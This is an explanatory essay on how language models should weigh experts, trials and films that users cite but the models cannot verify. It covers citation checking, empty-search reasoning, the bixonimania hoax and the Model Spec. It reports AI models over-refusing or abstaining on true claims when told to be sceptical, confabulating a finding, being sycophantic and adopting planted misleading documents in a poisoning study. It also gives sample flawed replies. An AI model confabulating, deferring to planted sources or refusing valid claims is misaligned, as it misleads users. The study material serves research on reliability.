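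To use that knowledge, the model needs a good idea of both today's date and its own cutoff, but its sense of each is unreliable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this with 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. A model that names Pyeongchang is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. Models trained to follow instructions declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave an answer that was current at their cutoff only 25% of the time. This may be partly because people keep writing about an event for years, so the latest events are always thinly covered when training begins.

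Models can also be wrong about their cutoffs. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but it answered questions accurately about news up to late 2024. Placing its cutoff too early should make a model more cautious, because it has more reason to think it has missed something.

Tests of fact-checking give mixed results. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply on claims from after the models' cutoffs. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that accuracy rose after the cutoff for two OpenAI models, from 73% to 80% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 80% for GPT-3.5. These gains may not mean that the models handled new information well, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that turn out to be false, and a model that rejected everything unfamiliar could therefore get a high score. Separate figures for true and false claims would show whether this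 happened.

Models are much more likely to accept that an event happened when the prompt contains a report of it. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave six models 1,802 questions about events between November 2024 and April 2026, all later than the cutoffs they used for the models. Each question came with a short passage in the style of a news report. With true passages, the models answered 72% to 87% of the questions correctly. With false passages, they gave the planted wrong answer 72% to 94% of the time, so they mostly accepted whatever the passage said.

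Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told the models to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. All six models became less accurate on true passages. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on these passages fell by 19.5 points, while its adoption of false answers fell by only 12. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 19.3 points and its adoption of false answers by 4.4, while o4-mini adopted more false answers than before.

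The same prompt did even more harm on older events, which the models often already knew about. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because it abstained. Telling a model to be sceptical can make it reject true claims without stopping it from accepting false ones, sometimes on the same question. When asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini abstained if the passage gave the right name but repeated the wrong name if the passage gave that instead.

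### When "I have no record of it" means little

Under the earlier assumptions, if a model didn't recognise a working researcher, the chance that the researcher was invented rose from 20% to 29%. Those figures came from researchers with an established record. If half the real researchers whom users cite became known only after the cutoff, the model would fail to recognise 80% of the real ones instead of 60%, and the chance of invention would rise only to 23%. For a documentary said to have come out last month, the chance would stay at 20%, because the model wouldn't recognise it even if it were real.

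Local sources, such as a talk at the user's hospital or a film that a regional station showed once, may also never have appeared in any text that a developer could collect. A model would then have no record of the talk or film even if it was real, so the missing record is no reason to think that the user invented it.

Software that checks citations by looking them up can still wrongly flag real sources. Zhao and colleagues name non-English journals and media outlets as one cause of these false alarms, which people often have to resolve by hand. There is less evidence about how models treat non-English sources when relying on memory. In Brzezinka's small test with Polish athletes, Gemma declined to describe obscure real athletes at least as often as invented ones. PhantomBench found similar behaviour towards rare and invented concepts.

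Even a much better test than a model's memory can raise many false alarms. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, extracted 2.2 million references from computer science papers and searched for each one automatically, first in academic databases and then on the web. The search failed to match 2,530 of them. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking these by hand:

| What the unmatched reference turned out to be | Number | Share |
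|---|---|---|
| A real publication, correctly cited | 1,301 | 51% |
| A website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 | 19% |
| A reference with a wrong title or other wrong details | 136 | 5% |
| Untraceable | 603 | 24% |

The search missed fewer than one in a thousand genuine references, but invented references were so rare in these papers that about three-quarters of the "missing" references still pointed to something real. A failed search would be much stronger evidence that a reference was invented if it had been copied from a chatbot, where invention is far more common.

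The references with wrong details resemble what a user might half remember. One cited a real paper on explaining neural networks under a much shorter title, and neither Google Scholar nor a computer science database found it under that title. Some of the untraceable references may also be genuine. The same group of researchers had repeatedly cited one paper that nobody else could find. Xu and colleagues counted it as a "ghost", although they suspect that such references point to internal or restricted documents.

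They also asked 13 models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references. On average, the models accepted only 30% of the valid ones. Baidu's ERNIE rejected every invalid reference, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. Twelve of the 13 models scored below 50% overall, which is worse than random guessing and suggests a problem with the choice of references or the scoring. Even so, ERNIE's result shows that a model can seem excellent at detecting fakes by rejecting nearly everything.

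A fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows three verdicts on a claim: "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". The checker may choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim, and must choose "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't mention the subject. The paper explains that, without this rule, a model acting as judge treats missing evidence as contrary evidence and labels too many claims as false.

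The rule is slightly too strict for sources, because a source's absence from a record can count against it if the record ought to be complete. Xu and colleagues checked a reference to a paper called "Heimdallr" at a 2021 computing conference and found that it wasn't in the full proceedings. But a model working from memory has no complete list of sleep researchers or documentaries to check for Dr Oskvold and her film.

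## What can a search settle, and what can it not?

A model with a search tool can look for Dr Oskvold in other people's records instead of relying on its memory. If it finds a report of her trial, it can usually tell by reading the report whether it says what the user remembers. It is harder to settle whether cherry juice cures insomnia, because a search can only find more sources, which the model also has to judge.

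### Checking a citation step by step

Researchers have built several tools that check the references in papers and student work. Taken together, their methods suggest a procedure that a model could follow when a user cites something:

1. Split the citation into author, title, year, venue (the journal, conference or publisher) and any identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article.
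2. Look up the identifier, then search for the title and authors in more than one database.
3. Compare any near match with the citation, field by field.
4. Open the source and make sure it is the right one.
5. Find the passage that bears on the user's claim and compare the two.
6. Check whether the publisher has retracted the source.
7. See what independent sources say about the author, the publisher and the claim. This habit of professional fact-checkers is known as lateral reading, because they leave the page in front of them and open others beside it.

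A search needs more than one database because each has gaps. According to *CheckIfExist* (2026), Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, while OpenAlex has the broadest coverage but its records vary in quality. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a workflow for teachers who mark computing dissertations, recommends also searching for variants of the title, such as typos, different subtitles and translations.

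Finding a record of a paper does not show that the paper supports the user's claim. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a program for checking manuscripts, calls a match in Crossref "necessary but insufficient", and the program then compares each claim with the text of the cited work. The software in *RefVerifier* (2026) also compares the title on the first page of each downloaded file with the reference. Without that check, a model could compare the user's claim with the wrong paper.

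### When is a near match the same source?

People rarely cite a source exactly as a database lists it, so a checker has to decide how much difference to allow. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 references from four models and scored each one against the closest records in two databases:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

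Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in authors' surnames and v is the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. The value of y is 1 if the years agree, 0.5 if they are one year apart and 0 otherwise. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.85 as a match and a score below 0.60 as a fabrication, and left scores in between unresolved.

When they checked 100 references by hand, 31 of the 32 matches were real and 29 of the 33 supposed fabrications were fabricated. Of the 35 unresolved references, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained unclear. So the formula works well at the extremes, but a middling score is little help in judging whether a reference is real.

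If a reference has the right title, authors and venue but its year is off by two, it scores 0.85 and just passes. One with the right title, year and venue but none of the right authors scores 0.80, which leaves it unresolved. Naser used a similar formula that gives the year a weight of 0.2 and ignores the venue, and he counted a score of 80 out of 100 as a confirmed match. The reference with the wrong authors would pass under his formula.

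*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes a reference with a real title, venue and DOI. Its listed authors are all prominent in the field, but none of them wrote the paper.

A formula like this is little help with Dr Oskvold's trial, because it depends mostly on the title and the user didn't give one. Searching for a real trial that fits the description, tart cherry juice for insomnia, would make more sense. That search could find the trial by Losso and colleagues, which a search for the name "Oskvold" would miss.

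### Invented references with real parts

Many invented references borrow from real ones. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66 were entirely made up, and 50 of those 66 had titles that suited the topic. Some of the 100 included working links to different papers.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, audited 50 survey papers on language models, which contained 9,012 checkable references to scholarly works. Thirteen were fabricated, and nine of those were what İlter calls chimeric, meaning that they combined parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist.

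One of the nine references cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with the correct preprint identifier but invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm the reference. Comparing the listed authors with the real ones would have exposed it, but that check flagged only two of the nine. Five had titles so altered that the search didn't find the real work, and the software had recorded the other two as variant titles by the same authors.

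Real references can look just as suspicious. One survey wrongly credited a *Nature* news feature to "Jo, A." İlter suspects that a database picked up part of the illustrator's name, Paweł Jońca.

The checker can also introduce errors. In January 2026, the first version of İlter's paper reported that 17.0% of the citations in the same surveys could not be traced. İlter checked again after a reader's question and found that the rate of fabrication was 0.14%. The software had read the references from PDF files, where it often joined a DOI to the text that followed and labelled the result an invented identifier. Of the 939 citations it had called phantoms, 652 led to the cited work once İlter read them from the surveys' source files, and none was a fabrication.

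A chatbot can make a similar mistake when a user has heard a name on a podcast and guessed the spelling. İlter's new method separates references that were "not found" from those that were "not checked" because a lookup failed. The distinction matters for a model too, because a search that times out is not evidence about whether Dr Oskvold exists.

### Comparing the source with the claim

Opening the source matters most when a real paper is cited for a finding it doesn't contain. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude told him the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper has nothing to do with memory and contains no such figure. Its title, authors and DOI would have passed every check, and Illingworth noticed the error only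 because he knew the paper.

Even a model that has found the right record may copy it wrongly. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) reports experiments in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 used web search to turn informal citations into full references, and 6.7% of the results had wrong details. For example, the model changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". No such errors occurred when the model used a bibliographic database, whether it wrote the entries itself or software copied them across.

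For the cherry juice question, the model would start by comparing the claim with what the trial measured. A trial that found longer sleep in adults with insomnia supports a much weaker claim than "cures insomnia". The abstract often shows this, but details such as the dose may appear only in the full text, which many journals keep behind a paywall.

### Experts, documentaries, books and private documents

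A search for an expert can turn up a staff page, a list of publications and, for doctors, an entry in a public register. A matching name does not prove the expert's identity, because two researchers can share a name and the university on the page may not exist. Confirming that an expert said something is harder than confirming that she exists. If Dr Oskvold made her claim in a radio interview, there may be no written record of it, even if her career is easy to trace.

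Similarly, a film database, a broadcaster's schedule or a festival programme can show that the documentary *The Sleepless Valley* exists, but a synopsis won't mention every study in the film. To check whether the film covers the trial, a model would need a transcript or subtitles. Even then it would know only how the film describes the trial, so it should also look for the trial report.

A model can search for a book in library catalogues or by ISBN, and the *sciwrite-lint* software looks up both ISBNs and Library of Congress numbers. The last digit of an ISBN is calculated from the others, which catches most typing errors, but about one random number in ten has a valid last digit. A catalogue entry seldom shows what a book says about a particular claim, so the model may be able to confirm that the book exists but not what is in it.

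A public search is usually useless for a private document, such as the slides from a talk at the user's hospital. The *RefVerifier* software labels references like unpublished manuscripts "unvalidatable", which keeps them separate from suspicious ones. Even if the user pastes in the slides, the model can't tell whether they are authentic.

### What an empty search shows

Suppose there is a 30% chance, before any search, that Dr Oskvold's trial is invented. Suppose also that a search for an invented source finds nothing 95% of the time and otherwise turns up something that looks like a match. How much an empty result shows then depends on how often the search would find a real source. If it finds 95% of them, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the trial is invented as

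(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 0.89

If the search finds only half of real sources, the 0.05 becomes 0.5, and the probability that the trial is invented falls to 0.285 / 0.635, or about 0.45. The trial is then slightly less likely than not to be invented, whereas the same empty result made it very likely when the search missed only 5% of real sources.

Szeider's experiments give an idea of what real searches miss. He took 104 real computer science papers and described them roughly as a person might, for example as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With web search alone, the model failed to find 30.1% of them. With a tool for searching DBLP, a computer science bibliography, it failed to find between 1.3% and 1.6%. The table applies these rates to the example:

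| Kind of search | Real sources it finds | Chance of invention after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| DBLP tool in Szeider's test | 98% | 96% |
| Very good search | 95% | 89% |
| Web search in Szeider's test | 70% | 57% |
| Patchy search | 50% | 45% |
| Search for a private document | 5% | 30% |

The DBLP result is a best case, because Szeider drew all the papers from DBLP. The assumed 5% rate of false matches for invented sources may also be too low. Both kinds of search returned the wrong paper for 15% to 19% of the descriptions, so a search for a vaguely described invented source would probably turn up a false match more than 5% of the time. It is therefore especially important to compare any match with the citation.

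The starting probability matters as much as the search. For a reference copied from a published paper, a starting probability of 30% is much too high. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of one in 370 for PubMed Central. If we start from that rate, an empty result from the very good search raises the chance that the reference was invented to only about 5%.

Further searches may add little because databases often share their gaps. A regional journal missing from one may be missing from the next. If two searches each found half of real sources independently, two empty results would raise the probability from 30% to about 61%. If both always missed the same sources, the second would add nothing, and the probability would stay at the 45% reached after the first. İlter checked 326 doubtful references by hand and found 19 real works that the automated searches had missed, along with 79 items such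 as blog posts, technical reports and theses.

An empty search of PubMed is fairly good evidence that nobody called Oskvold published a clinical trial of cherry juice in a major medical journal in 2019. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of a documentary that may have aired once on a regional station.

### Bixonimania

A search can also find a source that exists and clearly supports the user's claim, even though the claim is false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created such a case when she and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. She wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers.

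The team began with blog posts in March 2024, then uploaded two papers to Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The first appeared in late April. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on 6 May and was presented as a trial with an "r-BS design".

A human reader could hardly have missed the warnings. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university and its city don't exist. One paper stated, "This entire paper is made up". Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the authors thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and acknowledged funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

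Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, describes what chatbots said in April 2024 about the invented disease, bixonimania. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

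Some of these replies were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about eyelid discolouration and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only her symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as allergies and conjunctivitis. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen.

She presents the case as a lesson about training data. But Copilot and Gemini were repeating the invention within weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually need longer than that to train and release a model. The chatbots seem more likely to have found the posts on the web.

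To find out that bixonimania was made up, a model would have had to read the preprints' methods or acknowledgements, or look up the university. Checking the identifiers would not have helped, because the preprints had real DOIs. Comparing the claim with the papers would not have helped either, because they did describe bixonimania.

Lateral reading soon became harder. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around their eyes. The study cited one of the fake preprints and mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition. Anyone who looked for a second source would now have found this study, but it was no more independent of the preprint than the follower in Goldman's example is of the guru.

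Agreement between chatbots has the same weakness. Naser found that when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, so agreement can help filter references that models produce from memory. But Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all treated bixonimania as real, probably because they relied on the same few posts.

*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, 23 months after posting it and three days after *Nature* published its report. Before those dates, a search for retractions would have found nothing. Such delays are probably common, since publishers had taken no action on nearly all the papers the *Lancet* audit flagged. A missing retraction notice is therefore only weak evidence that a paper is sound.

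A retraction notice can also be easy to miss. The notice for the *Cureus* paper has its own DOI, so someone with an old copy of the article would have to look for it. When a model finds a notice, it should read the reason for the retraction. If the data were made up, the paper no longer supports the claim, but a dispute over authorship may leave the findings intact. Either way, the retraction doesn't show that the claim is false.

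Chatbots gave inconsistent answers about bixonimania in March 2026. According to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, ChatGPT called it "made-up" on 11 March but still occasionally described it as a "proposed subtype". Copilot called it "not widely recognized", which is true but suggests that some doctors recognise it.

The case shows that a few posts can mislead several chatbots, but we can't tell from it how often this happens, because the reports quote individual replies and don't count how many times each chatbot got the answer right. Repeating the test now would tell us little, since a search for bixonimania mostly returns articles about the hoax.

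### One misleading document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured a similar effect under controlled conditions. They studied deep research agents, which plan a series of searches, read the results and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, the team chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. The documents varied in style, from academic papers to social media posts, and in how authoritative the institution behind them appeared. After checks, 5,933 documents remained.

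The researchers inserted these into the material available to two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, rather than publishing them online. Each system ran on three different models. The researchers then counted how many reports presented the false conclusion as true, excluding those that only mentioned or rejected it.

No report adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more planted documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. Placing them near the top or the bottom of the search results also made little difference.

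Appearance mattered more. The team also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, supplying the documents as local files while leaving its web search on. This is close to what happens when a user uploads a paper. The table gives the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion:

| Planted documents | Open systems | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from high-authority institutions | 61.0% | 54% |
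| Papers from medium-authority institutions | 57.7% | 46% |
| Papers from low-authority institutions | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blogs from high-authority institutions | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles from high-authority institutions | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts from high-authority institutions | 37.5% | 28% |

Models can add such signs of authority without being asked. When the team was choosing a model to write the documents, one candidate, GLM-5, credited its text to a "Dr. Elena Rostova." The researchers counted this as a fault because a named author gives a document extra authority.

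Timing had the largest effect. The system adopted the misleading documents' conclusion in 40.5% to 44.2% of reports when it received them before or during the research, and in 85.5% when it received them just before writing the report. When the documents arrive earlier, the system still has a chance to find evidence against them.

The models could recognise these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues had kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading, and three of those five also ran the open systems. So a model can reject a document when asked to check it and still adopt its conclusion while doing something else. Since models readily defer to tool results, checking probably has to be a separate step. Even then, the models may not spot every misleading document, because the team had discarded any that the five models disagreed about.

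The team tried two remedies on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction, similar to lateral reading, to treat findings as unverified until other evidence supported them and to base the main conclusions on primary or independent sources. Adoption had ranged from 60% to 76% across models, and this instruction reduced it to between 37% and 57%. The second remedy, in which another agent checked the finished report claim by claim, reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both worked best for two models, with adoption as low as 15%, but worked slightly worse than either remedy alone for Intern-S1-Pro.

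One reason the instruction didn't work better may be that the default setup planted three documents, attributed to different institutions, that all supported the same conclusion. A system that looked for a second source could have found another planted one. The second agent searched the same material, so it faced the same problem. The measure counts only false conclusions, so it can't show whether the remedies also made the system reject sound documents.

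### Claims that are already circulating

In Zhu's study, researchers planted the documents, but chatbots with search also encounter false claims that other people spread. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported on tests in which it asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, including some about wars and royal disputes. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the claims. A correction on the web doesn't help if the chatbot fails to find it or gives it too little weight.

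NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) came out two days later with a more favourable result. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted and that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests used different claims. Someone had already debunked each of NPR's narratives, whereas Full Fact asked some of its questions before it had written about the claims.

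Full Fact has since begun testing chatbots more systematically. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. But answers to the same question sometimes changed from day to day, and chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current. A model that finds a real source therefore also has to check its date and look for anything newer.

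## What should the reply say?

After any search, the model still has to reply to the person who asked how much cherry juice to drink. Chatbot companies publish documents about how they want their models to behave, which give some guidance, though less about cited sources than one might expect.

### What developers ask for

In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the sections on honesty, sycophancy, uncertainty and accuracy don't mention experts, papers or films that users cite. Readers have to infer from more general rules how a model should treat Dr Oskvold.

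The rule against sycophancy comes closest. On objective questions, the facts in a reply shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question, and the model shouldn't change its position "solely to agree with the user". So someone who says they believe in cherry juice should get the same facts as someone who asks whether it works. But this rule is about users' own opinions and doesn't clearly cover source deference, which Kumar and Chopra found even in models that hardly gave way to users. Banning all deference to sources would be too strict, since some citations are good evidence.

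The rule against lying also covers omissions that would materially change the user's understanding. A model seems to break this rule if it recommends a dose without challenging the claim "cures insomnia". Under the rule on accuracy, a model should leave out any inessential detail it is unsure of, such as an invented number of patients.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. In the cherry juice example, a model with no record of Dr Oskvold's trial could describe the trial's findings correctly only by luck, so it should not answer on that point. But it can give a hedged right answer about the juice, which ranks above no answer. The evasive reply, which answers neither point, therefore falls short of OpenAI's standard.

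OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. The guideline on expressing uncertainty, however, can be overridden by context alone. A user who is obviously in a hurry might therefore get fewer caveats, but still shouldn't get a false confirmation.

OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The question about Dr Oskvold contains at least one such premise. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core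 Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An older example has the same weakness. A user asks, "So you know how the Earth is flat?", and the recommended reply politely mentions the scientific consensus. That works because the model has reliable information about the Earth's shape, but the example doesn't show how to reply when the model can't verify whether Dr Oskvold ran a trial.

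Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says the constitution emphasizes character and virtue.

Written rules don't guarantee good behaviour. As *SpecEval* (2025) points out, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec or accidentally teach a model behaviour that conflicts with it.

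### Four replies about cherry juice

A model without a search tool might simply agree with the user about Dr Oskvold's trial:

> Yes, Dr Oskvold's trial showed that tart cherry juice cures insomnia. Two glasses a day should be enough.

The dose is close to what people drank in the trial by Losso and colleagues, so the second sentence isn't bad advice. The trouble is the first sentence, which confirms that the trial exists, that it found what the user remembers and that the juice is a cure. Someone who believes this may put off treatment that works better.

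A model that confabulates can sound more careful:

> Dr Oskvold's 2019 trial followed 64 adults in Bergen for six weeks. Those who drank 240 ml twice a day fell asleep 23 minutes sooner, though she warned that the effect faded when they stopped. *The Sleepless Valley* includes interviews with several of them.

This reply drops the word "cures" and includes a limitation, but the limitation is invented, as are the 64 adults. Adding "I believe" would hardly help, because OpenAI ranks even a hedged wrong answer below giving no answer.

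False doubt might look like this:

> Dr Oskvold does not exist, and neither does the film. An AI-generated source has probably misled you. Cherry juice has no effect on sleep.

The first sentence is right only by luck. The second is a guess about where the user got the information and may embarrass someone who misremembered a name. The third contradicts several published trials, and a user who later finds one will have good reason to distrust the model about the rest.

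A good reply needs to be longer than any of these, mainly because it describes the evidence on the juice:

> Tart cherry juice may help you sleep a bit longer, but I don't know of good evidence that it cures insomnia. There are only a few studies, and their results are mixed. In one, adults over 50 slept longer after drinking 240 ml twice a day for two weeks, so you could try that amount if the sugar isn't a problem for you. I don't recognise Dr Oskvold or the film, so I can't tell you what either found. A large trial comparing the juice with a placebo in people with insomnia could change my answer. If you've been sleeping badly for months, it's worth asking a doctor about other treatments.

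### Why the good reply is built this way

The reply begins with the juice because that is what the user asked about and the model can answer without knowing anything about Dr Oskvold. If it began with a paragraph about unverifiable sources, an impatient reader might never reach the dose.

The opening sentence also corrects the word "cures" by describing the evidence for the claim, so the correction would stand even if Dr Oskvold turned out to be real. The user learns how well supported the claim is, which is more useful than knowing whether Dr Oskvold exists. An exact probability would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. By default, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and to give percentages only on request.

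"I don't recognise Dr Oskvold" describes the model's own knowledge, so it is true whether or not she exists. "I haven't read Dr Oskvold's trial" implies there was a trial, and a model without a search tool can't know that "there is no record of Dr Oskvold". The second half of the sentence, "so I can't tell you what either of them found", gives the practical consequence and makes the user less likely to hear an accusation.

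A reply that doesn't confirm a source should also avoid implying elsewhere that the source is real. A model can write that it doesn't recognise a trial and then refer two lines later to "her finding" or "the effect the film describes", which accepts what it has just declined to confirm. A phrase like "the trial you mention" is safer.

The sentence about a large placebo-controlled trial gives the user something specific to look for. If Dr Oskvold's trial is real, the user can check whether it fits that description. The sentence also shows that the model would change its answer if given good evidence, but not if the user only repeated her name.

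The reply doesn't ask for a link, because the model can give a useful answer without one. OpenAI wants models to try context and search first and to ask the user only if they are still uncertain. Even then, a model should usually attempt an answer and mention what would improve it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model asked about popular colleges in Rochester should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction, instead of first asking which Rochester is meant. But if the user had asked "What did her trial find?", the model would have nothing to offer without the paper, so the most helpful reply would be to ask for a link.

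### How the reply changes with the case

**With a search tool**, the model can replace "I don't recognise" with what it did, such as "I searched PubMed and the web for Dr Oskvold and the film and didn't find either." This lets the user judge how much the empty result means. If the search finds the trial by Losso and colleagues, the model could add, "You may be thinking of this one." It shouldn't replace the user's trial with that one without saying so, because the match is only a guess. A quick search is enough for a question about juice, especially as the model needs to look up the evidence on sleep anyway.

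**A medical decision** calls for more checking and a different order. Suppose the user writes that, because of Dr Oskvold's trial, they are going to stop taking their sleeping tablets tonight and drink cherry juice instead. The reply should begin with the danger:

> I'd urge you not to stop your tablets suddenly, because some sleeping tablets cause withdrawal symptoms when people do. It's best to talk to your doctor or pharmacist first. I can't confirm the trial you mention, and I don't know of good evidence that cherry juice can replace medication.

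If the user's plan depends on a source the model doesn't recognize, the reply should say so near the top. OpenAI advises models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. In one of its examples, the model is shown a blurry photograph of a pill bottle. It should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine, because guessing "ibuprofen" could be dangerous and a bare refusal wouldn't help. An unfamiliar trial poses a similar problem, except that the user may not be able to supply the trial.

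**If the user pastes the text of the trial**, the model can read it instead of relying on the user's memory. It might write, "In the text you pasted, people slept longer on average, but most still had insomnia at the end, so it doesn't show a cure." The words "in the text you pasted" matter because the model still can't tell whether the text is authentic or complete. The model should also check how many people took part and whether there was a comparison group.

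When a user pastes text only to have it translated or proofread, OpenAI's models should leave the content alone, but in a chat they may point out a problem separately. A model could translate the sentence about Dr Oskvold faithfully and add below it that the word "cures" looks too strong. If a developer's software requests only a translation, the model should leave out such comments, since they might end up in the published text.

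**An internal company report** needs almost no comment on whether the model recognises it. Suppose an employee preparing a slide writes that the Oskvold team's third-quarter report shows that 12% fewer customers left. A model outside the company would never have seen the report, so the employee learns nothing from "I don't recognise this report". The model can write "According to the third-quarter report" and continue with the slide. It should search the company's files if it has access to them. If it doesn't, the only question worth asking is whether the figure means 12% or 12 percentage points, because the answer would change the slide.

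**In fiction and role-play**, a model is expected to invent details. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article. Supplying them isn't lying, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. A model helping with a film script can likewise invent a clinic, 64 patients and a rival for Dr Oskvold. If the user then asks, "Does it actually work? I've been sleeping terribly", the model should leave the story and answer truthfully.

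An advertisement is different, even if the user calls it creative writing. Customers who read that Dr Oskvold's trial proved the juice works will assume there was a trial, and OpenAI's default against misleading people covers third parties as well as users. The model could write the advertisement without the trial, or leave a marked gap for a reference the shop has checked.

**When a source is real but misquoted**, the model can be more direct. If the user says that Losso and colleagues proved the juice cures insomnia, the model might reply, "That trial found that people slept longer, which is a much weaker result." A model relying on memory should add "as far as I remember", because it may have the details wrong too. It doesn't need to discuss how the user came to misquote the trial.

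### When is an unfamiliar source worth mentioning?

It would be tiresome for models to flag every source they don't recognise, because people often mention names in passing. Someone who writes, "My cookery teacher, Dr Oskvold, says to salt the water. How long does penne take?" wants the cooking time and doesn't need to be told that the model can't verify who Dr Oskvold is.

Developers also have a commercial reason to cut such remarks. In its release notes for the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and said the changes responded to user feedback. This suggests that some users disliked the caveats, though the notes don't show whether those caveats concerned sources.

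Flagging can also sound like an accusation, which would often be wrong. At Li and Shi's recognition rates, if 20% of the working researchers users cite were invented, about 71% of those a model flagged would be real. If only 1% were invented, about 98% would be real. This is a good reason to avoid saying "this researcher may not exist", but a much weaker reason to avoid "I don't recognise this researcher", which is true whether or not the researcher is real.

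Saying nothing can also mislead the user. The user writes as if the trial showed a cure, and an answer that goes straight to the dose seems to accept that. The user may reasonably conclude that the model has information about the trial. Making clear that the juice isn't a proven cure removes most of this danger. Leaving out the film then does little harm, and for a casual question it might be fine to leave out Dr Oskvold as well.

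A conditional answer can spread an unverified claim. Suppose a model replies, "If Dr Oskvold's trial found that cherry juice cures insomnia, two glasses a day should work." A hurried reader will remember the two glasses and forget the "if". Someone may also paste the reply into a forum, where another chatbot can find it, as probably happened with the posts about bixonimania. The reasoning is also bad, because a trial can report a cure that doesn't work.

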